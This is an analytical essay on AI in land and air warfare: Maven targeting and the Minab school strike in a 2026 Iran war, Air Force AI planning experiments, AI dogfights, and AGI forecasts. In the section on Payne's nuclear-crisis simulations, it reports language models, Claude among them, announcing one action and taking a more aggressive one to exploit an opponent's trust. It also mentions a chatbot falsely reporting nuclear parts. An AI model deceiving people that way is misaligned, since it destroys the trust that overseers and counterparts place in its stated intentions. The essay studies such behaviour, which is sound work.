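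Biddle expects armies to respond by adding vehicles with jammers and anti-drone guns to the usual mix of tanks, infantry and engineers, to protect moving columns. Meduza reported in July 2026 that such defenses were still at an early stage. It added that the Israeli army in Lebanon had the same difficulty concentrating its forces as the Russians and Ukrainians, mostly because of Hezbollah's cable-guided drones. Israel has well-trained troops and controls the air, so poor training and a lack of air power cannot fully explain the difficulty there. But Hezbollah also held up the Israelis in 2006 without such drones.

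## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps steer drones over the last stretch of their flight. In the American and Israeli air war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, AI did part of a military staff's work, turning sensor data into lists of targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The software came from Palantir, an American data company. In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, predicts that people will remember the war as the first large combat operation driven by AI.

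Targeting is part of force employment. A staff that finds targets and assigns weapons to them faster makes better use of the weapons it already has, so Biddle's theory gives no reason to dismiss software that speeds up this work.

### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon replaced it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting platform. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, combined 179 sources of data on one map. Such sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent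 of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

Image-recognition models search the incoming pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. A user then selects a target, and the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that before Maven, people had to move each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

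Officers use Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, alongside the image recognition. Language models let them query the data in ordinary English, and can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. One unnamed official credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase.

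People still confirmed the labels, chose the targets and weapons, gave the orders, and kept legal responsibility. Michael Horowitz, who with Ryan Grauer had tested Biddle's modern system, later oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that commanders must still make sure an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and is proportionate.

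The best evidence on staff numbers comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the team of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, and the Pentagon has not published a comparable figure for Iran. CSIS also says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. The number of targets hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready, and on how much of the target list planners prepared in advance.

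The later pace of the war suggests that these other limits mattered. By 8 April, after 38 days, the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 325 a day after the first day, less than a third of the opening rate. The software had presumably not become slower, so aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets were probably in shorter supply.

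### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International puts the death toll at 156, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Amnesty found that guided weapons had hit the school and 12 structures in the neighboring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The missiles seem to have worked as designed, since the Americans had listed the school as part of the military site.

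*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes satellite images that show the school and the base on the same grounds in 2013. By 2016 there was a fence between them and a separate school entrance, and by December 2025 people were visibly playing in the yard. Both American target databases carried notices that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were not updated. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had ignored the notices for the sake of "expediency."

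*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the Pentagon's review. An analyst had noticed changes at the school site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

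Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Others also blame people. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and the sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) agreed. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

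Those precedents show that a military can make such mistakes without Maven, and the false record about Minab predated the software. But the officials in Bloomberg's account blamed over-reliance on AI as well as bad data, and over-reliance is a human error that could not have happened without the tool. Maven also cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice the problem. A slower staff might have made the same mistake, or might not have reached a low-priority site on the first day.

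Software can also introduce its own errors. In a separate case that Torpey describes, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon parts on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship.

Nearly all the public evidence on the causes of the Minab strike comes from unnamed officials. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that early assessments pointed to American responsibility within a week, and that investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had done it. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on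 US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold back its report until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

### What the strikes achieved

In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools were helping American leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react." By July, he had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. O'Connor adds that in late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Turse (2026) had already concluded in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, that the president had achieved none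 of his stated goals.

The White House's total included at least 1,450 sites in Iran's defense industry, 1,500 in its air defenses and 2,000 used for command and control. Those figures measure American effort, not how many missiles and drones Iran had left or how quickly it could replace them. Nine months of fighting show only that Iran kept enough to continue.

Biddle's idea of exposure suggests one reason. A headquarters or a factory stays where it is, but a crew can move a missile launcher or hide it in a tunnel. A US Air Force-commissioned history of the 1991 bombing found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile missile launchers. AI can search far more images than people can, but it cannot mark a launcher that no sensor has detected. It can also miss or misidentify objects that sensors have detected. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing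 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS reports that Maven has improved a great deal since the early exercises, so these figures probably understate its performance in Iran.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the attacks with military victory. That criticism is fair, but it does not prove that speed was useless. A launcher may stay in the open for only a short time, and a staff that needs hours to approve a strike will miss it. The campaign might have achieved even less without Maven, though nobody can test this. Long before AI was available, bombing had often failed to force governments to give in.

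The war is also a poor test of Biddle's theory, which covers only land battle. In Operation Michael, the German infantry attacked before the British could recover from the bombardment. No ground attack followed the thousand strikes of 28 February, so Iran's leaders had time to recover. Fast targeting might be much more useful to a general whose troops were ready to advance at once.

### Checking and choosing

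The campaign does provide evidence about how a military staff works once software does part of its job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 analysts each work eight hours a day, and that each target takes three hours to find and assemble and one hour to check. They can process 200 targets a day. If software reduces the first three hours to almost nothing, the same analysts can properly check 800. If their commander wants 1,600, they have only half an hour to check each one. They also have half an hour each if he keeps the number at 800 but halves the number of analysts.

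Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. Checking targets replaced finding them as the slowest step. Pentagon leaders pressed for more targets rather than using the time saved to check each one more carefully, and the teams for preventing civilian harm had already shrunk by about 90 percent over several years. These decisions about how to use the technology had more to do with what went wrong at Minab than the quality of the image recognition did.

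The order in which analysts checked targets made sense, since bombing a launcher's old location is useless once it has moved. But the school building had stood in the same place for years, and speed mattered least against fixed targets like this. Planners could have kept unchecked fixed sites off the first day's list and struck them later, though this would have given anyone inside a warning.

Horowitz thinks the larger danger lies with the senior leaders who use Maven as a dashboard, because the training and set procedures that discourage weapons operators from trusting a machine too much don't necessarily apply to them. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it only copied the way a staff already worked. He thought checking the results afterwards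 mattered most. The military had not begun the usual detailed intelligence review of Minab by early July, more than four months after the strike.

Software may take over much of the checking too. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that should rule it out, and these have reportedly caught some errors. A check of this kind might well have saved the school, and it would let a small staff handle a long list more safely. But it would not have shown Cooper what to attack in July, when his list was nearly empty and Iran was still fighting.

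## Experiments in which AI makes command decisions

Commanders decide what to attack, which forces to use, in what order and by what route. Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing how much of this work software can do. To take over force employment as Biddle defines it, AI would have to combine different weapons, use terrain, react to surprise and deceive an enemy who was adapting to its methods. Experiments so far have mostly tested one or two of these abilities at a time, usually in a simulator.

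### Planning software against military staff

The Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) are two-week events in Las Vegas where programmers build planning tools and military staff test them in a simulated war. In the first, in 2025, the tools helped a command staff make decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making*. In the second, that August, software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it, as Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. They were about as accurate as the human staff, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts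 battle management speed and accuracy*.

The software far outperformed human staff in the third experiment, held in September 2025. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied tools to draft courses of action, which are outline plans for which forces will do what, and when. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, Henley reports that AI drafted plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable and tactically valid. American, Canadian and British staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

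Part of this gap came from how the Air Force set up the test. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organizers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most of the participants knew air operations but little about ships or electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data beforehand, and under pressure the humans often forgot or misremembered them. The developers of the best tool had meanwhile standardized every spreadsheet and translated the written instructions into a form their software could use. The Air Force also compared the best tool with human plans in general, though a comparison with the best human team would have been fairer.

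The advantages in speed and memory still matter, because staffs in a war would also face unfamiliar problems, too much to read and too little time. The test covered combined arms better than anything else in Biddle's list. A plan for a bomber attack, for example, might have to coordinate cyber operations, reconnaissance, refueling and the suppression of air defenses. But the scoring measured whether a plan was workable, not whether it would beat an enemy who was free to respond. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organizers announced events such as airfield closures by hand. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a staff produces a plan it can carry out. Breaking Defense reports that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

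In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of these steps in one experiment. One tool identified objects in the incoming data, a second matched forces to them, and a third drafted courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes an officer whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and a week later could do five or six in the same time. Practice may explain some of that improvement. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a DASH event in which participants had to react to an unexpected change in the rules of engagement while they were working. Henley gives no scores comparing AI with human staff for that event.

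### Flying against human pilots

Air combat allows a more direct comparison of AI and human pilots, because they can fight each other. In early trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI flying simulated F-16s beat human pilots in all five fights. But its developers had not yet trained it to follow safety rules, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024).

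The agency then moved the software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. The X-62A later flew close-range dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first of their kind. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The first dogfight took place less than a year after the first installation.

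Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that such dogfights were routine by September 2026 and that researchers were turning to combat beyond visual range, where pilots find each other with sensors and fire from far away. The Swedish manufacturer Saab had already tried this in 2025 with Centaur, an AI pilot from the German company Helsing. Breaking Defense reports that Centaur flew a Gripen E fighter against a real Gripen D, using live sensor data to track it. GovConExec reports that the testers also changed the mission and withheld essential data, which makes this one of the few trials with an element of surprise.

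Working with real sensors is harder than working in a simulator, which can give software the enemy's exact position. In April 2026 the X-62A used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights (D'Urso 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38, a training jet (Ryan 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). An intercept means flying into position against another aircraft, which is easier than defeating a pilot who is trying to do the same to you. In the newest trial, which was further from a real fight, a semiautonomous drone fighter launched a real missile at a target that existed only in software (Stassis 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

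These trials show that AI can maneuver a real aircraft against a thinking opponent. They cover very little of the modern system, because a dogfight between two aircraft involves no infantry, artillery or reserves and offers few places to hide. DARPA plans to move on to groups of aircraft under a human commander. In July 2026 its program manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war (DARPA 2026).

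### Language models in simulated battles

Land battle is closer to Biddle's subject, but the published experiments take place almost entirely in computer simulations. An early example is COA-GPT, which used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to draft courses of action quickly. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that scoring such planners on enemy casualties or ground gained can teach them to favor wasteful attacks, because those attacks can score well. Scoring casualties, ground and time separately, as Biddle does, would expose such attacks.

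*IFPV* (2026) comes closer to the methods of 1918. Its language models write an operational plan, and a simulator then calculates movement, weapon range, the chance of a hit, damage and suppression. Another program acts as the enemy and responds while the plan is under way. The simulation can therefore show the planner that its infantry needs covering fire, or that the enemy has moved to block its route. But the programmers decide how suppression works. If they make shelling stop a defender from firing for a fixed time, the best plan will depend on that time, though real defenders recover at different speeds.

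*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (October 2026) used a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to test cooperation. A team of AI agents defends an area with four gates against a team of intruders. Each intruder can fly to a gate and then to the center, or evade a particular defender. The agents receive no tactical advice, but the researchers wrote the list of tasks the agents can choose from, the formula they use to bid for tasks and the software that carries out their moves. The experiment therefore tests how well agents divide up work more than whether they can invent a defense. The intruders always use a cheaper, weaker model so that every defending team faces the same opponent. This makes the teams easy to compare but gives little evidence of how they would do against an equal opponent.

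The simulation also pauses until every agent has answered. In Ukraine, a drone crew may attack within seconds of spotting a target, so a defender who took a minute to choose a gate might choose well but too late.

A German project simulated about 5,000 fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that the results depended less on the number or quality of the vessels than on how their capabilities worked together. Biddle would expect this from combined arms, although his theory does not cover the sea. Tactics from language models usually lost to tactics from AI agents specialized for the task. A commander could use both, with a language model interpreting the orders and specialized software handling the maneuvering.

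### Bluffing and forecasting

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed test of deception so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a crisis, over 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could simply react to the other.

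The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that went up to 1,000, but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on this scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Once a crisis became nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. In effect, Claude built up trust and then exploited it, and its opponents failed to adapt.

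Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. In one of the games with a deadline, it had been restrained for 18 turns. On the 19th it ordered a large nuclear attack, and a random accident built into the game turned the attack into all-out war. Gemini had noted in another game that its opponent's false alarms might conceal a real strike, but still forecast that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat. Claude made a similar mistake one turn before the end of a game it was winning, when it mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness.

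These games show that language models can mislead an opponent and form a detailed picture of its behavior, but that this picture can be badly wrong once the opponent changes its habits. There were few games, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the effects of time pressure are hard to separate from those of the scenario.

Deceiving a real army also takes far more than a false announcement. Before the 1918 offensive, the Germans had to move whole divisions at night and keep their guns silent, and one careless unit could have given them away. A model in Payne's game could mislead its rival by announcing one action and choosing another. It did not have to hide troops, use terrain or rely on subordinates who might misunderstand the plan.

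### From the simulator to the field

Every simulator follows rules written in advance. *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game for language models, includes several things that matter to Biddle, such as limited visibility, mountains that block ground fire and passes that ground units must use. But tanks in the game can never cross mountains, and players always receive a list of the passes. The German attack through the Ardennes in 1940 succeeded partly because French commanders had misjudged how quickly tanks could get through wooded hills. Players in the game cannot make that mistake, or exploit it when an enemy makes it, because they are given every usable route.

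Fast planning can make errors in the rules more dangerous. The second DASH experiment produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, about 300 for each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software writes 300 plans for an attack, each with a true 50 percent chance of success, and that a simulator's estimates are off by up to ten points in either direction. The highest-rated plan will score almost 60 percent but still fail half the time. If a human staff wrote only three such plans, the best would score about 55 percent on average. The larger search has mainly found the plan with the most inflated estimate. A wide search does help when plans differ greatly in quality, but the top plan's score will still tend to be too high, and the commander cannot see by how much.

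Participants in DASH 3 also had more complete data than they would have in war. They received tables giving the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. In war those probabilities change as the enemy moves, hides or alters its equipment, and some reports are false. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that wargamers still don't really know how to incorporate the fog of war, even for their own side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he also suggested AI might help by imitating individual commanders and operators.

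An enemy who learns is even harder to simulate. A trick that fools one human commander may fail against the next, but if an army used the same software in every headquarters, a trick that worked once might work along the whole front. An enemy with a copy of the software could also rehearse against it thousands of times before the war began. Varying the software's decisions would make this harder, but the software would then sometimes choose a plan that looked slightly worse.

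The air-combat trials show that developers can overcome some of these difficulties. The AI pilots learned in simulators and, after extensive changes to their software, flew real aircraft. But engineers understand the physics of flight well, and they could use each test flight to correct the simulator. They cannot correct a model of an enemy's decisions this way until the enemy has fought. Software that plans routes or allocates fuel will therefore probably transfer from simulation to real operations better than software that predicts how a defender will react.

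### How quickly the results age

When AI fails a test, the result soon becomes poor evidence of what newer models can do. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) found language models at an early stage of strategic reasoning, but it gave results for only one example model and used fixed rules to turn that model's objectives into plans. In November 2026, Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit*, an article by a professional wargamer, reported that AI could now play a decent though imperfect enemy, and that a year or so earlier most such uses had been demonstrations. Academic papers also lag behind the newest models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, still treated GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 as frontier models, though both dated from 2024.

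A failure may also have a simple cause. In the second DASH experiment, one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and the U.S. Air Force found that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier result that AI could not do the job would have been wrong within days. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could not take account of meaningful differences between opponents. By early 2026, the models in Payne's games were describing one rival as erratic and another as a habitual bluffer, and the descriptions largely matched how the rivals played.

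All these experiments used systems weaker than AGI, so their results suggest a minimum for what AGI could do, not a maximum. If a model from 2025 could draft a workable plan in a minute, a later one can presumably do so too, and it may also succeed at tasks the earlier model failed.

A model's tendencies are harder to predict than its abilities. Payne found that his models' styles of play closely resembled those of an earlier generation in a simpler game, where OpenAI's models had also been too cooperative. In the nuclear games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with AI players, and argue that nobody yet knows what causes such escalation. Developers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be free of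 it. Defense in depth depends on a willingness to give up forward trenches, so a general would want to know whether an AI planner that never concedes in a crisis would also refuse to give one up.

### The missing contest

The US Marine Corps has just begun an online tournament, scheduled from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which military personnel play against AI in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that the software, made by the company Strategy Robot, adjusts its strategy during the game instead of following a script. The tournament should show how well AI copes with opponents who try to surprise it, though only within one simulator's rules.

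Nobody has published the results of a similar contest with troops in the field. It would need two units with equal equipment and training, one following plans from AI and the other from a human staff. The exercise would have to be free play, with both sides choosing their own actions instead of following a script. Armies already hold exercises in which one force fights another. In a 2026 war game, a Ukrainian drone regiment inflicted such losses on an American armored brigade of 3,500 that the organizers had to keep returning destroyed units to the game, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment ‘decimates’ 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team*. But the two forces had very different equipment, so the result doesn't show how much the quality of command mattered.

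A single exercise would not be enough either. Even if the two sides were equally good, the AI-directed side would win at least seven battles out of ten about one time in six. It would very rarely win seventy or more out of a hundred. A hundred brigade exercises would be far too expensive, but an army could afford many more battles between companies of about 100 soldiers. The companies would also have to exchange staffs halfway through, in case one had better soldiers.

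The human commanders should then have time to study their defeats and try again. If the AI-directed company kept winning with the same weapons, losing fewer soldiers and taking more ground, software would have supplied what Biddle calls skill. If its advantage disappeared after the third or fourth battle, the humans would have adapted to their opponent faster than the AI did.

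## The case for discounting AGI's military effect

Until someone runs such a contest, people forecasting AGI's effect on war have to reason from earlier technologies. The strongest argument for discounting that effect has four premises:

- Forecasters have repeatedly expected new technology to transform land war, and have usually overstated the change.
- Enemies adapt, and a new weapon's advantage shrinks as they do.
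- Armies absorb technology slowly, because they also have to change their training, organization and habits.
- AI does only part of the work of making a decision and still needs human judgment.

If all four hold for AGI, it should do roughly what precision weapons did. It would help skilled armies defeat unskilled ones with few losses of their own, and matter much less when both armies fight well.

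The size of the discount depends on how often past predictions came true. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five predicted revolutions was real. Someone who knew nothing else about AGI would give it a 20 percent chance, or odds of one to four. If they then learned that AGI has a trait three times as common in real revolutions as in false ones, the odds would rise to three to four, or a chance of about 43 percent. The past record should therefore count for less as evidence grows that AGI differs from earlier technologies.

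The available lists don't reliably show how often predicted military revolutions happen. Biddle set out to list overrated inventions, so all six of his examples are failures, while *Cavalry to Computer* counted revolutions that happened and left out predictions that failed. People have also underestimated new technology, as most commanders did before 1914. The record is still a good reason to be cautious.

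An essay from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, assesses AI with the same test as *Cavalry to Computer*, looking for new methods and organization as well as new technology. Its main historical example is the aircraft carrier. The American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft, and CSET credits the American advantage to better methods and organization. CSET judged AI unlikely to reshape war in the near term because neither the United States nor China had reorganized its forces around it. That reasoning works well for a tool whose users have to invent the methods, but less well for AGI, which could do that intellectual work itself.

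### Prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give the most careful version of the premise about judgment. Goldfarb studies the economics of AI, and Lindsay is a political scientist. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, about the present as well as the future, so software that recognizes a tank in a photograph is making a prediction. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

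Consider a staff hunting for a mobile missile launcher. Its data are drone video, radar and intercepted signals. From these, software predicts that a truck parked under some trees has an 80 percent chance of carrying a launcher. An officer still has to decide whether that is enough. If *B* is the value of destroying a launcher, *C* is the harm of hitting an innocent truck and *p* is the probability that the truck carries a launcher, a strike is worthwhile when

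*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the officer thinks a mistake would be as bad as a success would be good, the threshold is 50 percent and he should strike. If the truck is parked beside a clinic and he thinks a mistake would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent and he should wait. The prediction is the same in both cases, and he cannot determine from the video what *B* and *C* should be.

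Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier. If software finds 500 suspicious trucks instead of five, the staff have to decide whether to strike each of the 500. Sometimes a commander can settle these decisions in advance with a rule, such as striking any truck that is far from buildings and that the software rates more than 90 percent likely to be hostile. The software can then act alone, and power moves toward the top of the organization. When cases differ too much for a rule, people lower down have to judge each one, so the army needs better-educated junior staff.

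But better prediction also makes some choices easier, which weakens the argument. At 99 percent certainty, the officer would hold fire only if he thought a mistake would be more than 99 times as bad as a success would be good. Very accurate software would therefore leave a smaller share of cases as hard choices, even as it produced more cases.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the usefulness of AI to depend on how good the data are and how hard the judgment is:

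| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

The launcher hunt's place in this table depends on the conditions. In open desert, with drones overhead and no civilians nearby, software could handle most of the hunt. In a town under cloud, the staff would have less data and harder choices. Goldfarb and Lindsay think war is usually closer to the town case, because information is unreliable and governments, allies and officers disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

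### How an enemy would respond

An enemy can attack each part of the decision. The launcher crews could put out plywood decoys, corrupt the software's training data, or carry missiles in milk trucks, a tactic absent from that data. They could also park beside clinics so that a mistake would do more harm, and publicize every civilian death so that the attacker's voters and allies argue about whether to continue. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expected wars fought with AI to be long, indecisive and controversial.

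Militaries are already learning to deceive and disrupt AI systems. Steckler describes American Marines who fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms. The 2026 war on Iran also became long and controversial, although Iran did not cause the error at Minab, where the Americans relied on an outdated American record.

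Enemy adaptation limits today's AI and would still partly limit AGI, which could not find a well-hidden launcher if nothing gave it away. But disguising a launcher as a milk truck exploits machine learning's tendency to fail on cases unlike its training data. A competent officer would suspect milk trucks after one fired a missile, and software as generally capable as that officer should too. Enemies would keep inventing tricks against AGI, but each might work for a much shorter time.

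### The work that information systems create

Armies have automated parts of decision-making before. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe how machines first took over much of the movement and firing, and how computers and sensors later did much of the work of collecting and sharing data. Each change put more strain on the work left to humans. Guided bombs, for example, let smaller forces do the job of large ones but required more complicated command and control.

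Lindsay examined this problem in his book *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). In modern operations, personnel struggle to connect systems, negotiate access to one another's data, customize software, work around configuration faults and keep everything secure. The tools they use to reduce uncertainty also create new uncertainty. For example, when a valley looks empty on a digital map, a commander can't be sure whether it contains no enemy or a data feed has stopped working. Faster operations also bring more units, agencies and allies into contact, and each may interpret the same information differently.

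The unconnected databases behind the Minab strike fit this account. But in the Army's exercises with Maven, about 20 people did the work of 2,000. That suggests a large reduction in coordination work, even if the figure of 20 leaves out the engineers who kept the data flowing. Lindsay's findings are therefore a good reason to expect hidden work around any new system, but a weaker reason to expect the total amount of work to grow.

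How much AGI would help depends on the kind of coordination involved. Matching incompatible databases, writing the software that joins them and noticing when a data feed has failed are intellectual tasks, which AGI could do by definition. But persuading an ally to share secret intelligence depends on trust between governments, and better software would not settle that.

### Eight obstacles to adoption

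Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, illustrates his eight obstacles to the US military's adoption of AI mostly with drones:

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as assistants to helicopters |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed the Switchblade drone's aircraft and another its munition |
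| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, an old surveillance drone |
| Industrial challenges | The United States relies on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 but got clearance for operations only in 2019 |
| Integration into units | Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective |
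| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire |

His longest example combines several of these. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones. The brigade's commander said this raised the mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make the pairing permanent, but it chose the Shadow, an aging surveillance drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in winds that the Apache handled easily. Helicopter crews had little attention to spare for a drone that often needed help. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army nevertheless kept the program until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

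Pressure from the top did not solve the problem either. In 2023 the Pentagon launched its Replicator program, promising several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades costing about $100,000 each. Steckler points out that the Army had just taken twelve years to replace its fitness test.

Militaries sometimes adopt weapons faster. The LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone copied from an Iranian design, went from contract to combat in less than a year. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects that a total war against an equal opponent would lower most of the obstacles, but that building factories and retraining a whole force would still take time.

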